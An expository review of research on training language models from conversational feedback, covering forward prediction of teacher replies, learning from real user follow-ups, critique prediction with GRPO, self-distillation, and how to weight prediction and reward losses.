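One remedy is to make the learner give some random answers so that it keeps making mistakes. When half of the answers were random, accuracy stayed at 95 per cent or above. Making a quarter of them random prevented a collapse in the repeat but not in the first version, even though at least a fifth of the answers must have been wrong. Outside a simulation, few people would put up with an assistant that guesses half of the time.

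Balancing avoids this problem. The program keeps every exchange it has seen. It chooses a training example by picking one of the teacher's distinct replies at random, then a story that received that reply. Corrections therefore keep their share of the training even when new ones are rare, and those from the first round remain available. This is easy when the teacher is a script that repeats its phrases, but people seldom use the same words twice, so the program would first have to group similar replies.

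The third remedy is to add the reward. Reward-based imitation (RBI) has the opposite problem from forward prediction, because it has few rewarded answers to learn from while the learner is usually wrong. RBI alone needed four rounds to pass 95 per cent accuracy. Combined with forward prediction, it reached 99 per cent in the first round and never fell below 94, without random answers or balancing. The combination did not end up more accurate, scoring 97 per cent in the sixth round against 98 for RBI alone. In this experiment, predicting the teacher's words made learning faster, and the reward kept it stable.

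Li and colleagues also tried an ordinary policy gradient, which did about as well as RBI with a suitable amount of random exploration. They did not combine the policy gradient with forward prediction, so their joint method still differs from the sum that the Baidu learner minimises.

### Ten thousand replies from crowd workers

For the experiment with people, Li and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some workers wrote questions about films. The learner first trained on 1,000 of these with the right answers, then answered another 10,000, and workers wrote a short reply to each answer. These replies were much more varied than scripted ones. One worker approved an answer with "Yep! That's when it came out." When the learner gave a person's name as a film's genre, another worker reminded it what the question had asked for.

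The learner also received rewards for a fraction $r$ of the 10,000 answers. The table gives its accuracy on about 8,000 test questions, in per cent:

| Training | $r=0$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBI | 33.3 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| FP | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| RBI and FP | 43.1 | 43.8 | 44.3 | 44.1 |

The combination scores clearly higher than the other methods in every column, but the reward contributes little to this. At $r=0$ there are no rewards for the new answers, so the RBI part can train only on the 1,000 labelled questions, yet the combination still scores 43.1 per cent. Rewarding every right answer raises this by one percentage point, or about 80 test questions, which could easily be due to chance. The advantage comes mostly from predicting people's replies while continuing to train on a small set of known answers.

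The rewards probably add so little because they go to answers that the learner already gets right. With an initial accuracy of 33.3 per cent, the learner would have earned about 3,300 rewards at $r=1$. Training on those answers mostly reinforces what it already knows, whereas the replies to the other 6,700 often contain an answer it doesn't know.

The workers didn't give the rewards either. The answers to all 10,000 questions were already known, so the program could calculate which replies deserved a reward, without the mistakes or omissions a person might make. The experiment therefore tests people only as a source of words.

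The workers who wrote the replies were unusually well-informed teachers, because their instructions included the correct answers alongside the learner's. Their replies are therefore more reliable than those of ordinary users, who often ask because they don't know the answer. The workers were also told to vary their wording and warned that copied replies would be rejected.

When Li and colleagues replaced the workers' replies with scripted ones, the combination scored 38 to 41 per cent with a plain yes or no and 47 to 49 per cent with corrections. Training on the workers' own replies gave a score in between, as expected, because they mixed both kinds. Supervised training reached 42.9 per cent with 5,000 labelled questions and 47.6 per cent with 10,000. By that measure, the 10,000 replies helped about as much as 4,000 extra labels. They saved no labelling in this experiment, because the workers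 needed the right answers to write them. Such replies would be useful where people react to answers anyway and nobody has labels.

The experiment had only one round of human replies, so it couldn't show whether the collapse also happens with people. A second round with scripted replies raised accuracy from 47.8 per cent to about 50, and rewards or random answers had little effect. At that level the learner still gets about half of the questions wrong, so it has plenty of corrections to learn from.

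### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) extended forward prediction, previously used on questions with known answers, to small talk. The chatbot estimates from the conversation whether its partner is satisfied. If the estimate is too low, it apologises, asks "What should I have said instead?" and learns to predict the partner's reply. If the partner seems satisfied, the chatbot learns to imitate whatever the partner says next.

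Imitating the partner works here because both sides of small talk have the same role. The Baidu learner's role differed from its teacher's, so the teacher's questions were often the wrong thing for it to say. Hancock and colleagues doubt that the partner's ordinary messages would be useful when the roles differ, but they expect the answers to the chatbot's question to remain useful. In a sample of 200 of these answers, 53 per cent were sentences the chatbot could have used word for word. The rest were suggestions, instructions such as "answer the question about having children!", or lists of options.

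The same parameters predict ordinary replies and feedback, with a special token before the feedback to keep the two apart. Hancock and colleagues measured how often the network picked the right reply out of 20 candidates:

| Added training examples | With 20,000 human examples | With 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied partners | 35.4% | 45.0% |
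| 60,000 answers to the chatbot's question | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

The feedback helped more than the ordinary messages, perhaps because it responds to the chatbot's mistakes. Feedback on recent mistakes also helped slightly more than older feedback. Retraining the chatbot halfway through collecting 40,000 answers raised accuracy by 0.4 points compared with collecting them all at once.

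This design has no reward loss. The estimate of satisfaction only decides which messages go into which training set. Hancock and colleagues did try something close to RBI, by training the chatbot on its own replies when the partner seemed satisfied. With 20,000 human examples, accuracy fell from 30.3 to 22.7 per cent. RBI had worked for film questions because a rewarded answer was certainly right, which made it a much better example to copy than a chat reply that merely didn't annoy the partner.

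The chatbot's partners were paid crowd workers whom the researchers had told to chat naturally. None of them was using it for a purpose of their own, although the paper's title mentions deployment.

### What real users say next

WildChat, a later collection, contains over a million real conversations between ChatGPT models and people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Weston also co-authored, used a language model to sort the users' messages. About 27 per cent opened a conversation and 40 per cent made a new request. Another 27 per cent tried a request again with feedback, such as a clarification or complaint, and 5 per cent repeated one without feedback. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction.

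These figures support the NIPS reviewer's objection that real conversation partners don't always say "right" or "correct". Satisfied users mostly move on to a new topic. If a network were trained to predict their next message, much of its training would go toward guessing that topic.

Jin and colleagues therefore use the follow-up to produce a better answer instead of training the model to predict it. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, first answers the user's original request, then uses the follow-up to rewrite its answer. They discard rewrites that a separate reward model scores below the original. Training makes the remaining rewrites more probable relative to the original answers.

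A language model then compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations held back from training. Llama won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before training and 52.0 per cent after. But a version that rewrote its answers without seeing the user's follow-up reached 46.3 per cent, so the users' words account for only 5.7 percentage points of the 19.5-point gain. In a small study with ten human judges, the trained model beat the original Llama 72.6 per cent of the time.

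Without quality filtering, only about a tenth of the gain remained. Some users give harmful feedback or contradict their earlier requests, which Li's crowd workers had no reason to do. The number of teachers also mattered, as conversations with 1,268 users produced a better model than a similar amount of data from ten.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a reward model nor a rewrite. They show the model the user's follow-up $o$ and check how this changes the probability of each word $y_i$ in the earlier answer to the conversation $x$. The change serves as the advantage in a policy gradient:

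$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains. When the complaint is added to the model's context, the model assigns lower probabilities to the extra words in its answer. If a word's probability halves, its advantage is −0.69, and training makes that word less likely in such answers. An unrelated follow-up hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

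Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improved slightly on all five tests after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, these two scores still rose, to 50.7 and 84.5, but the score for difficult mathematics and programming tasks fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Even with the selected conversations, the smaller Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on the difficult tasks, though it gained 8.2 on AlpacaEval.

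*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports less encouraging results. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones in most of the logged conversations, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without the complaint in view. They then trained two smaller models on these answers. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the trained models' scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more precise requests, it lowered their scores in all four, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow precise requests less closely.

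They also tried using only whether the feedback was positive or negative, making praised answers more probable and answers that drew complaints less probable. This is closer to learning from a reward, and its results were also mixed.

The filtering or the tests may explain why Jin and colleagues got different results, since their judge took each user's earlier conversations into account. The judges could also be making errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that language models used as judges failed to prefer a valid response over a corrupted one. If so, they may also miss improvements that a user would notice. That would make the negative results less conclusive, but it's no reason to assume the opposite.

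People's follow-ups might also supply the reward that Li and colleagues had to calculate from known answers. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on real conversations, without asking anyone to compare answers. Its models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion.

Zeng and colleagues developed the closest modern method to the joint objective, but they haven't yet tested it with people. Their assistant learns to predict the user's reply to each draft and also trains with GRPO on a reward for solving the task with little effort from the user. Adding the prediction loss raised the score from 77.8 to 79.6 on mathematics, 47.0 to 51.1 on programming and 18.0 to 19.1 on writing. The user in these experiments was a larger language model, and Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

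### Learning from one's own users, round after round

The difficulty that Li and colleagues started with doesn't arise in logged conversations. The WildChat users were reacting to ChatGPT, so the follow-ups in the training data stay the same however much the new model improves. The model can't run out of corrections, but it also gets none for its own new mistakes.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a system that learned from its human partners. The model played a game with people, trained on signals in those interactions and then played again. All six versions improved in each of the first three rounds, and the best one continued for three more, with its success rate rising by 51 percentage points in total. At the end, the researchers tested the untrained model again to check whether the players had simply become better at playing with it. Its success rate had moved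 only from 31 to 33 per cent, so the improvement came from the training. Pairs of human players still did better, with a perfect success rate.

Six rounds may be too few to reveal a slow decline. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small language models for up to a year of simulated days, in 127 runs. In the main experiments, the model shops online for a simulated user and trains each night on the attempts that a judge accepts, so the method is a descendant of RBI. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Over two weeks, the share of accepted attempts that had failed was a good predictor of how a run would end, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs.

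Keeping failed attempts out of the training data was not enough in the longer runs. One version used a separate model to read the user's reactions and accepted an attempt only when the user clearly approved. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks. They then declined slowly, although the accepted attempts were still good, and by day 60 they were no better than the runs in which the model judged itself. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons. The training also replays only the 150 most recent examples each night, whereas the balanced learner of Li and colleagues could draw on every exchange it had seen.

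## Does predicting critiques help large language models?

The learners studied by Weston and Li picked a short answer from a list, so a teacher could correct it in a few words. A language model may write a page of reasoning to solve a logic puzzle, and a teacher has to find the mistake in it to give a useful reply. Song and colleagues tested whether such a model solves more problems if it also learns to predict critiques of its attempts. Their learner solved 37 per cent of one kind of puzzle when trained with reward alone, and 88 per cent when it also learned to predict critiques. But the critiques came from a far larger model, so part of the gain may be knowledge the learner copied from its teacher.

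### An attempt, a critique and another attempt

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and the teacher was Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba with about 29 times as many parameters. The learner got a problem and wrote a first attempt. The teacher read both and wrote a critique, and the learner tried again after seeing it. Each attempt earned a reward, which for puzzles and mathematics depended on whether the final answer was right. The main test was the learner's first attempt, without a teacher, because users want a good answer straight away.

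The teacher gets the problem and the learner's solution but not the right answer, so it has to find any mistake on its own. It is told to give concrete hints in fewer than 200 words and to end every critique with either "Your previous attempt was correct" or "Your previous attempt was incorrect".

Training maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the loss on predicting the critique. GRPO optimises the reward term. In the experiments, the learner predicts only the critique of its first attempt. Song and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and published no comparison with other values, so readers can't tell from the paper how much the results depend on $\lambda$.

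The prediction loss treats the attempt as fixed. Otherwise, the learner could lower the loss by making attempts whose critiques are easy to predict. For example, it could answer "infeasible" to every maze puzzle and get much the same critique each time.

### What the learner gained

Three of the tests use puzzles that a program generates. In Knights and Knaves, five people make statements about one another, and the learner must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. In Binary Matrix, the learner must find how far each cell in a grid of ones and zeros is from the nearest zero. In Shortest Path, it must find a route through a grid with obstacles. Each test has about 19,800 training puzzles and 200 test puzzles.

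For mathematics, Song and colleagues trained separate learners on two problem sets, DAPO and DeepMath. They tested the learners on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME24, the 30 problems from a difficult American school competition.

The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct. In "GRPO with critiques", the learner makes two attempts with a critique in between but trains only on the rewards.

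| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
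| AIME24, trained on DeepMath | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

With 200 test puzzles, the choice of puzzles could explain a gap of about eight points between two methods, but not a gap of 50. The gains on MATH500 are much smaller, at 4 to 8 points over ordinary GRPO. AIME24 has only 30 problems, which is too few to show much. After training on DeepMath, the scores of 4.2 and 5.8 per cent differ by half a problem, and GRPO gained just as much when trained on DAPO instead.

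GRPO with critiques is the closest comparison, because its learner read critiques from the same teacher and lacked only the prediction loss. It reached 95.0 per cent on Binary Matrix, so predicting the critiques added less than three points there. On the other two puzzles, its first attempts were no better than those of a learner with no teacher. Song and colleagues conclude that giving the learner critiques as context isn't enough, which fits the results on those two puzzles but not on Binary Matrix.

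On Shortest Path, the learner trained by GRPO with critiques was right in 38.4 per cent of first attempts and 83.6 per cent of second ones. The reward may be partly responsible for the low first-attempt accuracy. A conversation normally ends once the learner gives a right answer. Without a discount, that answer earns a reward of 1 whether it comes on the first attempt or after the critique, so the learner has little reason to get it right the first time. However, critique prediction used the same kind of reward, and its learner was right in 90.5 per cent of first attempts.

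Ordinary GRPO avoids this problem because it allows only one attempt, but on Shortest Path its learner got stuck answering "infeasible" regardless of the grid. Its score of 38.5 per cent would make sense if about that share of the grids had no route.

### Why critiques might teach more than rewards

One reason is that estimating the reward gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts when only a fraction $\varepsilon$ succeed. Each training step used 256 first attempts. The untrained learner solved 0.1 per cent of Binary Matrix puzzles, or about one success every four steps. It solved 5.8 per cent of Knights and Knaves puzzles, or about 15 successes per step, so a shortage of successes can't fully explain why GRPO got no further than 37 per cent on Knights and Knaves.

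Song and colleagues also argue that rewards change too little of the network's representation, the numbers in which it summarises a problem and an attempt. The learner learns from rewards through its successful attempts, which may all be alike. If it succeeds on Shortest Path only when the grid has no route, rewarding those successes makes it more likely to answer "infeasible" but teaches it nothing about following a route. A critique that names the cell where the learner went wrong does give it information about how to follow one.

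The mathematical argument uses a simplified learner that gives each possible answer a score $b^\top z$, where $z$ is the representation and $b$ is a fixed list of weights. Suppose $z$ has two entries, one for whether a route reaches its destination and one for whether it avoids obstacles, and $b$ uses only the first. The reward can then improve only the first entry, because the second has no effect on the answer. Critique prediction uses a separate list of weights for each kind of critique. Predicting "you walked through an obstacle" requires the second entry, so training on critiques improves it.

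In this example, improving the second entry doesn't help the learner at first, because the learner's answers still depend only on the first entry. The second entry becomes useful once reward training also adjusts $b$. That can happen in a real network, but the proof keeps $b$ fixed.

The proof also assumes that all attempts come from the untrained model, so the data stay the same however much the learner improves. Its most important assumption is that the critiques cover the directions in the representation that the reward misses, which is close to what it sets out to show. Under these conditions, predicting critiques moves the representation in the missing directions. After $T$ steps, the expected squared distance is

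$$\rho^2\lambda^2\big(T\sigma^2+T^2\lVert m\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the learning rate, $m$ the average step in those directions and $\sigma^2$ the variation around it. Even random critiques could produce the first term, because random steps also lead away from the starting point. Moving is therefore not the same as learning something useful. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not prove reward improvement", so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

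### Giving the revised answer first

The paper's second method, self distillation, uses the critique to get a better answer and then trains the learner to give that answer at its first attempt. If the learner gets a puzzle wrong, reads the critique and then gets it right, the update makes the revised answer more likely as a response to the original puzzle. The gradient is

$$(r_1-\bar r_0)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0),$$

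where $x_0$ is the original problem, $y_1$ the revised answer, $r_1$ its reward and $\bar r_0$ the average reward of the group's first attempts.

The usual GRPO baseline would be the average reward of the second attempts, which often leaves no training signal when the critiques work well. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight second attempts are. Every second attempt then has an advantage of zero, so the learner gets nothing from them. If the baseline is instead the average reward of the first attempts, each second attempt has an advantage of 0.75. When 95 per cent of second attempts succeed, all eight are right in about two thirds of groups, and the usual baseline gives no signal in any of those groups.

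The learner wrote its revised answers with the critique in view, but the update is meant to improve the answers it writes without the critique. The standard correction for this mismatch multiplies each update by the ratio of the answer's probability without the critique to its probability with it. On AIME24, the logarithms of these probabilities differed by 142 on average, which is a factor of about $10^{62}$. Song and colleagues left the correction out and accepted a biased gradient. Versions that limited the ratio were less stable and scored lower. A version that imitated the correct revised answers also scored lower.

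Self distillation did better on creative writing, where a language model scored the texts from 1 to 10:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Critique prediction | Self distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.40 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench (many kinds of text) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.39 | 6.71 |

Critique prediction was ahead on the puzzles and MATH500, leading self distillation by about 8 points on Knights and Knaves and on Shortest Path, 2 to 4 on MATH500 and almost nothing on Binary Matrix. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques of puzzles and mathematics are easier to predict. They call this feedback "more subjective", presumably a slip for "more objective". Their suggestion seems reasonable, because a wrong sum has one correction, while a critic could object to any number of things in a story.

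The story scores call for some caution because Feedback Descent, which improves the prompt without changing the model's weights, reached 8.25 on LitBench, only 0.15 below critique prediction. On WritingBench it scored 5.30, worse than the untrained model with its ordinary prompt.

### Would "correct" or "incorrect" have been enough?

Song and colleagues also tried replacing each critique with one sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. They tested this on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, using both self distillation and GRPO with critiques. Self distillation did clearly worse. It depends on second attempts being better than the first, and the word "incorrect" gives the learner little help in improving its answer. For GRPO with critiques, the change made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, which the full critiques hadn't improved either.

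The experiment didn't include critique prediction, so it doesn't show how much of that method's gain comes from the explanations. Since every critique ends with a verdict, a learner that predicts critiques may also learn to tell right attempts from wrong ones. Models trained with Weston's forward prediction learned something from only a yes or no, though much less when nearly all answers were wrong. The same limit could apply here if the conversation ends before the teacher comments on a right answer, because almost every verdict is then "incorrect" and predicting it teaches the learner very little.

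### Critiques that the learner writes itself

Song and colleagues also let the trained model criticise and revise its own attempts at Knights and Knaves and MATH500 problems for up to five rounds.

They compared it with a learner trained by reward to critique itself, where a critique scored well if the next attempt was right. On mathematics, a learner with this training improved over the rounds about as much as one trained with GRPO without it. Adding the loss on the teacher's critiques led to much more improvement. In either case, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

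In this experiment, the conversations continued after a correct answer. This was probably necessary, because a model trained only on critiques of wrong attempts might criticize even its correct answers.

### How much comes from the stronger teacher?

Song and colleagues present critiques as a way to train models when there are no better solutions to copy. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to learn from, and human demonstrations are expensive. Their experiment doesn't test that situation, because the critiques came from a much stronger model. By the end of training on Shortest Path (step 616), the learner had made about 158,000 first attempts, and most of the wrong ones would have received a critique from that model.

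Some critiques include the solution. In a published Shortest Path example, the learner says that there is no route, and the critique lists one cell by cell. In an example from DeepMath, the learner gets its final addition wrong, and the critique gives the correct sum, 56,841. A learner that trains to predict such critiques is partly training on the larger model's solutions. But in the Knights and Knaves example, the critique points out a circular assumption and suggests looking for contradictions, without saying who is lying. The learner's second answer is right about all five people, although its reasoning is so vague that luck may have helped.

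The accuracy before and after a critique shows how much use the learners could make of the teacher's help:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO with critiques | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 → 11.9 | 35.2 → 63.6 | 88.0 → 91.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 → 0.1 | 95.0 → 97.8 | 97.8 → 99.3 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 → 3.4 | 38.4 → 83.6 | 90.5 → 97.6 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 → 58.3 | 57.8 → 74.1 | 63.6 → 79.3 |

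The untrained learner gained nothing from critiques on Shortest Path, so it couldn't read the answers off them, even if some critiques contained answers. After critique prediction, the learner's first attempts at Shortest Path and Knights and Knaves were better than the second attempts of the learner trained by GRPO with critiques, which had the teacher's help. The test puzzles were new, so it must have learned a way of solving them rather than memorised their answers.

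But it could have learned that way from the teacher, since a critique that traces a route cell by cell also shows how to search a grid. The learner learned less from the teacher on mathematics, where no single procedure solves every problem, and a critique still added almost 16 points after training.

Song and colleagues did not train the learner on Qwen's own solutions to the same problems or use a critic the same size as the learner, either of which could have separated the effect of critiques from that of a stronger teacher. Later experiments used weaker teachers or none, but they also changed the tasks and the training, so their evidence is indirect.

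Predicting the response to its actions can help a model even if no stronger model wrote that response. Shrivastava and colleagues trained models to predict the output of a computer terminal, which contains no expert advice. Adding this prediction to GRPO raised the success rate on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks, from 2.7 to 5.2 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2 to 10.8 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

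Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, combined prediction with a form of self-distillation, without a reward. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the results of its own actions, such as the output of a customer-service tool, while a copy of the model that had seen those results guided its choice of action. This method beat GRPO by 4.1 percentage points on customer-service tasks and by 3.6 on tasks that involve several apps. Its leads over an earlier method, which used the results only to inform the copy, were 6.4 and 10.7 points. This suggests that prediction itself helped.

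However, better prediction doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) criticises the assumption that it does, because the environment's next output includes much that has no bearing on what to do next. In its alternative, the model first writes out its beliefs about the environment and the open questions that could change its next action. Training on targets chosen this way worked better than predicting the next output. Critiques should have less of this problem because the critic has already picked out what matters, though a stronger teacher has an advantage in doing so.

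A model can also learn from critiques it writes itself. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B try to fix software bugs and then explain what had gone well or badly, using any available feedback, such as test results. They trained it only on the words of these explanations, with no reward and no other teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, its success rate rose from 44.2 to 49.2 per cent after 20 updates. GRPO reached 48.0 per cent after 40 updates. The two methods differ by only six tasks, but the model clearly learned from its own explanations without help from a stronger model.

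Light and colleagues also report that the model learned to solve individual tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts before training. After training, it solved two of these tasks in 1.75 and 3.29 per cent of attempts. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a model that already succeeds 1.75 per cent of the time has a 32 per cent chance of failing 64 times in a row.

Critiques from a small model can help if the model is trained to write them. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter critic, the same size as the learner, and rewarded it when the learner's revised answer was right. Accuracy on MATH500 was 36.6 per cent with GRPO alone, 39.6 per cent with fixed feedback and 46.6 per cent with the trained critic. (The paper describes the fixed feedback in one place as critiques from an untrained model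 and in another as a general request to think carefully.) A single model that acted as both learner and critic scored 46.8 per cent. The learner still received a critique before its final answer in these tests, so they don't show whether its first attempts would improve.

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that learning by self distillation eventually stops if the learner improves but the teacher, the model that interprets the feedback, does not. Its method trains both models and beat earlier forms of self distillation on science questions and programming. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger one. The critic doesn't have to know the answer, only to suggest a useful direction, and the stronger model then learns to do without the suggestion.

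## How much weight should each loss get?

Song and colleagues multiplied their critique loss by 0.2, while the Baidu researchers added their two losses with equal weight. Neither group published results for other weights. The choice matters because each update changes the same parameters to reduce both losses, and the coefficient λ determines which loss has more influence on that update.

Two earlier systems used fixed coefficients that differ by a factor of about 1,600. Google's neural translation system of 2016 multiplied its loss on human translations by 0.017 and added a reward loss. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained on human preferences, multiplied the gradient from predicting ordinary pretraining text by 27.8 and added the reward gradient. These coefficients alone don't show how much weight each system gave to imitation, because a coefficient's effect depends on exactly how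 the loss is defined. For a text of 200 tokens, the sum of the token losses is 200 times their average, so a λ of 0.01 on the sum is the same as a λ of 2 on the average.

Comparing the current values of the two losses doesn't help either. If every attempt counts equally, the GRPO loss is zero at the start of each update, because the advantages within a group add up to zero. The loss still changes the network, because its gradient is usually not zero.

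The balance also varies from task to task, because the model learns to predict every word the teacher says but may receive only one reward for a whole attempt. Suppose a model solves a task in 2 per cent of attempts, and GRPO compares 16 attempts at a time. In 72 per cent of groups, every attempt fails and there is no reward gradient. Those groups train the model only to predict the teacher's words, however small λ is.

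### When the gradients conflict

Let $g_R$ be the direction in which the shared parameters should move to raise the expected reward fastest, and $g_P$ the direction that improves prediction fastest. The combined step is proportional to $g_R+\lambda g_P$. For a small step, the change in expected reward is proportional to

$$\lVert g_R\rVert^2+\lambda\, g_R\cdot g_P.$$

If $g_R\cdot g_P$ is positive, learning to predict also raises the reward. If it is negative, the combined step lowers the reward once λ exceeds $\lVert g_R\rVert^2/|g_R\cdot g_P|$.

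If a network has two parameters and the gradients are $g_R=(1,1)$ and $g_P=(-3,1)$, then $g_R\cdot g_P$ is −2 and $\lVert g_R\rVert^2$ is 2, so the limit is λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the reward rises half as fast as it would without the prediction loss. At λ = 1, the reward stops rising, but prediction continues to improve. The limit changes during training because both gradients change.

Some methods alter the gradients instead of looking for a better λ. *GAC* (2026) lists several, including PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that directly opposes the other. In the example, PCGrad turns the two gradients into (0.4, 1.2) and (−2, 2). Their sum, (−1.6, 3.2), improves both the reward and the prediction. However, PCGrad has to compute the two gradients separately, whereas a weighted sum needs only one.

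Noise makes conflicts between the two losses hard to detect. *Bridging SFT and RL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised gradients as steady but biased, and reward gradients as less biased but noisy. A negative inner product between the two gradients in one batch may therefore be due to chance. *GAC* mixes the losses as $(1-\mu)\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\mu\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a supervised loss, and adjusts $\mu$ according to both the noise and the disagreement. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists other ways to set the balance, such as a schedule or a learned coefficient. Its own method switches between the two losses depending on how often the model's attempts succeed.

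These three papers combine reward with imitation of good solutions, so the supervised targets are text the model should produce itself. When a model is instead trained to predict someone else's replies, the targets may include text it should never produce in its own turn.

### A terminal in place of the teacher

The clearest measurement of λ for this second kind of prediction comes from Microsoft Research's ECHO, in which Shrivastava and colleagues train a model to predict what a computer terminal prints after each of the model's commands. The terminal runs the command and prints the result, which may be a list of files, an error message or nothing, but it gives no instruction or approval. A separate set of tests supplies the reward after the attempt ends, which is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

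The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\lambda\Big(-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O'}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where $O$ contains the positions of everything the model receives after its commands, and $O'$ leaves out the standard format warnings. Dividing by $|O|$ makes the prediction loss an average, so an attempt that prints a long log counts no more than one that prints a few lines.

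One pass through the model is enough to compute both losses, because GRPO already runs the whole transcript through the model to find the probability of each command. The same pass also gives a probability for every token of the output, which ordinary training ignores.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0.001 to 0.2:

| λ | Result |
|---|---|
| below 0.01 | too weak to have a reliable effect; the prediction loss sometimes rose |
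| 0.01 to 0.05 | useful |
| 0.1 | the model's success at its tasks levelled off or fell |
| 0.2 | training could collapse |

They describe these results in words and don't give the success rate for each value, so it isn't clear how much a poor choice within the useful range lowers the success rate. They write that they used 0.05 in all reported experiments, but their list of settings also includes 0.02, apparently for a model that had first trained on demonstrations.

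### How a model ends up doing predictable things

At λ = 0.2, some models collapsed into actions whose results were easy to predict but useless for the task. For example, a model that keeps sending the same malformed command gets the same error each time and soon predicts it perfectly.

The gradient doesn't directly push the model toward such easy commands, because the program treats the terminal's output as fixed text, as the Baidu and critique experiments treated the teacher's words.

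Shrivastava and colleagues don't explain the mechanism, but it seems likely to be indirect. A large prediction gradient changes the shared parameters and disturbs the model's choice of commands. More attempts then fail, and when all 16 attempts at a task fail, there is no reward gradient to correct the damage. The model keeps training on the results of its bad commands, which become more and more uniform.

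In another experiment that fits this account, they trained their best 8-billion-parameter model for 100 more steps with the prediction loss alone. On tasks like those it had trained on, its success rate rose by up to 3.8 percentage points. On harder, less familiar tasks, the model more often sent malformed commands or got stuck in loops, so they discarded every attempt that contained an invalid command. With this filter, the success rate at best rose by 10.0 points on Python scripting and 5.2 on a set of mixed terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a third set. Prediction without any reward can evidently help a model that already acts sensibly, but it becomes risky when most of the output comes from mistakes.

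### Why a constant weight fades

The prediction loss has less influence as training goes on, even if λ stays the same. As in the toy example with a thousand replies, the gradient for a word of probability $p$ is $1-p$, so a word the model already expects has little effect.

Shrivastava and colleagues measured prediction on transcripts of a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, doing held-out tasks. ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's average loss on these transcripts from 0.29 to 0.07 per token, while GRPO alone barely changed it. With ECHO, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 0.75 to 0.93, so $1-p$ fell from 0.25 to 0.07. At a constant λ, this reduces the pull on a typical token to less than a third of what it was.

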